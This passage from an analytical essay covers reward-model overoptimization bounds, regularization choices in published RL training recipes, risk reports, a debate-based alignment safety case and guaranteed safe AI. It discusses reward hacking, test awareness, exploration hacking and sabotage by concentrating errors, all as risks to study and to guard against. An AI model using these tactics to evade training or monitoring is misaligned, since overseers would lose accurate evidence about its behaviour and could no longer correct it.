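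That is mildly reassuring about KL regularization, but a search can miss the rarest texts, and it measures scores rather than errors. The independence assumption also looks doubtful. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold scores in the 2022 study should not have started to fall as policies moved further from the reference. Perhaps reward models make their worst errors on bad responses, such as long, confident answers with no substance.

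### Correlation between the proxy and the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between the estimated and true rewards on the reference policy's responses. They define reward hacking as optimization that makes the true reward worse even though this correlation was positive to begin with. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations over reference responses, their bound for a language model is

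true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ estimated gain − √( (1 − ρ²)(C − 1) ) ],

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and C is the trained policy's coverage coefficient.

The proof splits the estimated reward into ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The change-of-measure inequality limits how much a new policy can raise the average of that remainder, so any increase in the estimated reward beyond that limit must come from an increase in the true reward.

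With a correlation of 0.8 and an estimated gain of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.72 for a policy with C = 1.5. At C = 10, it guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 1. The bound does not assume realizability or depend on the size of the model class or the coverage of an unknown comparator. A developer could estimate ρ by having trusted people rate a sample of reference responses, although ratings are harder to collect than comparisons.

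The trained policy's coverage still makes the bound hard to use. For a policy with C = 10,000, an estimated gain of one standard deviation guarantees some true gain only if the correlation is above 0.99995. Real policies may well have far larger coefficients. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use the theorem mainly to argue for chi-squared regularization, which reduced reward hacking more than KL regularization did in four settings, including RLHF.

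### Whether a successful method supports its bound

Several groups have found that chi-squared penalties or ensembles reduce overoptimization, which is decent evidence for the idea of pessimism but much weaker evidence for the bounds. In practice, researchers choose β by trial or use an ensemble of three models where the proof requires tens of thousands, so the methods' success can't confirm guarantees whose conditions they don't meet.

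Simpler explanations also predict many of these results. Any method that limits how far a high score can raise a response's probability should be less vulnerable to a few wrong scores, even if the limit doesn't take the form the theory recommends. As Barla and colleagues note, ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization in experiments from 2023, before PEPO's theorem.

A test of the bounds would have to use their quantitative predictions. With everything else fixed, χPO's best β should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples, so one could train on 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 comparisons and search for the best β each time. If the best β did not halve at each step, that would show that the formula is a poor guide to choosing β, but it would not refute the theorem, since the β that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the true shortfall. One could also make good responses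 rarer under the reference policy, as Clay and colleagues did with movie quotations, and check whether χPO's advantage over a well-tuned DPO grows.

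## Training practice and published safety arguments

The theory is relevant to three training decisions: whether to penalize KL divergence from a reference policy, whether to reset that reference, and whether to train on fresh responses from the current model. Developers who publish their methods made most of these decisions by experiment, and theorists later explained some of them.

### What published training recipes do

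DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model with GRPO, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. The KL penalty's coefficient β was 0.001. The developers replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the first version of the model went through about 26 references in 10,400 steps. The model wrote 8,192 responses at a time, which the developers split into 16 batches and used once each. Only the first batch was strictly on-policy, because the model changed after each batch and had changed 15 times by the last one.

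Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of the resets they later analyzed, but their theorem combines resets with a strong penalty, and DeepSeek's penalty is extremely weak. With β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution can make a response up to e¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³⁴) times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The limited number of steps between resets probably did more than the penalty to keep the policy near its reference.

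ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia, also combines a KL penalty with resets, which its developers added because the penalty came to dominate the loss in long runs. Kimi k1.5 (2025) instead began with theory. Its developers derived the loss from mirror descent, an established optimization method that uses each round's starting policy as the reference. The loss fits log probability ratios to rewards, which makes both the penalty and the reset implicit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues later proved that a simplified version of this method, with linear policies, preserves coverage.

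Many other developers drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Olmo 3 (2025) also drops it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists several more recipes without the penalty. It also lists two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, and both reported large improvements. Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty directly and found that it pulled the policy back until the KL divergence was close to zero, and accuracy on competition mathematics leveled off.

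Dropping the penalty is compatible with the bounds when a program checks the answers, because an exact reward has no errors for the penalty to limit. A penalty toward a fixed reference also doesn't reliably keep a model from losing rare correct answers. Skywork's result also fits the account by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in which a strong penalty of this kind keeps the policy from reaching the optimum. A better test would compare training with no penalty, a penalty toward a fixed reference, and a penalty toward a reference that is reset during training, and score all three on both pass@1 and pass@k.

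*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. It also gives a mathematical argument for changing how GRPO estimates the penalty. GRPO had used the corrected estimate from the section on measuring coverage, which has the right average but the wrong gradient. If a sampled token has probability 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.0001 under the current one, the old gradient pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999. The new method multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the current policy generated the token, this reduces the weight to log 1,000, or 6.9, which is the correct weight for the KL penalty.

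That change may have removed some accidental protection for coverage. On fresh samples, the old gradient is on average the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which grows when a policy abandons responses that the reference policy gives. Any such protection would have been noisy, because abandoned tokens rarely appear in samples. Developers could check this by estimating both divergences. They can also compute every quantity in the argument for the new estimator, which probably helps explain why that argument changed practice when the coverage theorems mostly have not.

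DeepSeek uses a rough measure of coverage to choose tasks. It filtered one set of synthetic tasks for AI agents, keeping only the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 0.1 percent of the time has only about a 10 percent chance of passing this filter.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the last stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. The developers train more than ten specialist models, then train a final model to imitate them on its own responses. The loss is a weighted sum of the final model's KL divergences from the specialists. The developers compute it over the whole vocabulary at each token, because estimates from sampled tokens were too noisy.

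Because this is distillation, the developers could use the coverage profile to measure how well the final model covers each specialist's responses. The training loss is a poor substitute because it barely changes when the final model misses responses that a specialist gives. Even if the final model covers a specialist well, people may not prefer what that specialist writes.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Reference reset | Training responses | Role of theory |
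|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | β = 0.001 | Every 400 steps | Fresh, with 16 updates per set | Explained the resets later |
| Kimi k1.5 | Implicit in the loss | Every round | Sampled at the start of each round | Suggested the loss; the coverage result came later |
| ProRL | Yes | Periodic | Fresh | Explained the resets later |
| *DAPO* | None | Not applicable | Fresh | Little; the reason was practical |
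| Olmo 3 | None | Not applicable | Fresh | Little; the reason was practical |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Weak or none for mathematics | None described | Fresh; ignores some low-scoring responses that the model has moved away from | Suggested the new estimator |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, final stage | Toward the specialists | Not applicable | The final model's own | Little; the reasons were practical |

### How these recipes use preferences

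Comparisons play a small part in R1's training. DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them. They did train one for general helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. That filter probably removes noise, but it violates the proofs' assumption that the recorded choices are random draws with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A reward model fitted without the pairs with close scores will tend to exaggerate the gaps between responses.

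The developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This is early stopping to limit the overoptimization that the theory describes, and the developers chose the number of steps from experience.

*DeepSeek-V4* moves further from the setting of the theorems by dropping reward models that output a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model grades responses itself using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The guarantees in the earlier sections assume a reward model that is fit once to a set of comparisons and then held fixed. Because this grader changes during training, even the error ε in those bounds has no single value.

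### What risk reports rely on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. The part on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) makes eight main claims, none of which is a theorem about training. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Other claims concern hidden capabilities and the chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm.

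Safety arguments based on tests depend on how closely the tests match real use. If a model takes no harmful action in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of harmful actions is below 3 in 10,000 in situations like those tested. But if some situations are up to 100 times as common in use as in the tests, that limit rises to 3 percent. Nobody knows how large this ratio gets for a deployed model. If a model also recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in any real situation. Anthropic lists test awareness and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts among the limitations of its argument.

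METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report.

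It is becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If developers can no longer rely on limited capability as a reason for confidence, they will need stronger evidence about alignment, which some researchers hope theorems can help provide.

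### A safety case that depends on a theorem

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their coauthors, outlines one in which theory is central. It considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a sealed data center and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. To make the agent honest, developers train it through debate. One copy of the model argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a judge that imitates human judgment decides who wins.

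Buhl and colleagues' argument has four steps. First, training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy. Second, near any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong at most a fraction ε′ of the time. Third, continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising much. Fourth, the setting can tolerate that many errors. They call this an asymptotic guarantee because it infers approximate alignment from high performance in training.

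In one version, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions between updates. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the average loss per decision is of the order of 10/√T + 0.001. After 100 million decisions the two terms are equal, and further training can reduce only the first. The guarantee therefore depends on ε′, which plays the part of the uncomputable constant.

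The proof can give a value for ε′ only if training has come close to an equilibrium. A model might avoid certain winning arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The training record would then look the same as if no better arguments existed. The four-response problem had the same difficulty, because the data held no information about the value of responses that never appeared.

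Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to get them. They suggest freezing the debater that argues for an answer and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, its earlier reward probably didn't depend on the opponent holding back. This test works only if the opponent has stopped holding back. They also suggest estimating how much reward exploration should find by drawing many responses from a trusted model and keeping the best. Another suggestion is to train a separate model to predict the gains from exploring.

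Two other assumptions need evidence. The debate method discussed in the paper requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to individual claims don't change the final answer. The paper leaves the evidence for this blank, but notes that the method returns no answer on unstable questions, so instability makes it less useful rather than unsafe. The human judgments must also be free of large systematic errors. Trial debates on mathematics could test that, although good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

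The fourth step relies on an average error rate, but sabotage depends on how many errors occur in a single run. Suppose each run of the data center involves 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. A run then has 10 bad actions on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.35 percent. If the agent can choose when to make its errors, the average guarantees only that the chance is at most 50 percent. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the data center between runs to prevent coordination, but a limit on average errors doesn't stop an agent from concentrating them in a few runs.

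They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also doubt that ordinary training would reach the equilibrium in a realistic time, because the theory may hide "bad constants or exponents".

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a proof that its effects will stay within acceptable limits. This research program, known as guaranteed safe AI, aims for more than a low average error rate. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check it.

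When a safety proof relies on a world model, the uncomputable constant is the model's accuracy. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of a catastrophe under the model is at most one in a million. If d is the total variation distance between the model's predictions and what would really happen, the real chance is at most one in a million plus d. A d of 1 percent raises that limit to just over 1 percent, which makes the proof nearly worthless. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure by observation, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 3 million representative trials without a catastrophe.

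Dalrymple and his coauthors hope that people and AI systems can together build world models that people can inspect. They also want these models to represent uncertainty about which description of the world is correct, so that the proof can allow for it. This helps if the model includes an adequate description among its candidates, which is a form of realizability.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that for the most serious threats nobody has models or measurements good enough to connect those symbols to the physical world. The objection has less force for software, because a program's code largely determines what it does. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory can be very reliable, but proving that an AI system's advice will never contribute to a disaster would require a model of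 the people who follow the advice.

### Arguments for and against relying on theorems

Buhl and colleagues argue that a theorem is useful even before its assumptions have support, because it shows which evidence is missing. Writing the sketch gave them a research agenda and a clearer question. "Scheming" is hard to define, but whether a model is giving up substantial reward is at least a quantitative question. Huang, Jiang and colleagues make a similar case for theory in training, where tuning by trial and error is expensive and developers need some way to decide which changes to try.

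*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that AI researchers have tended to treat one as a justification for deployment, made after development. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it specifies the training, the setting and the argument together, before anyone has built the system. But a theorem can still draw attention away from hazards it doesn't cover.

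Dickson objects more specifically that people may transfer the certainty of a proof to a claim about the world that the proof doesn't establish. Steier warned of the same kind of misplaced confidence about linear theory and deep networks, as discussed in the section on measuring coverage. Buhl and colleagues reduce this danger by listing beside each claim what could make it false, and by leaving the evidence blank where they have none. Readers would lose that protection if someone later quoted only the error rate ε′.
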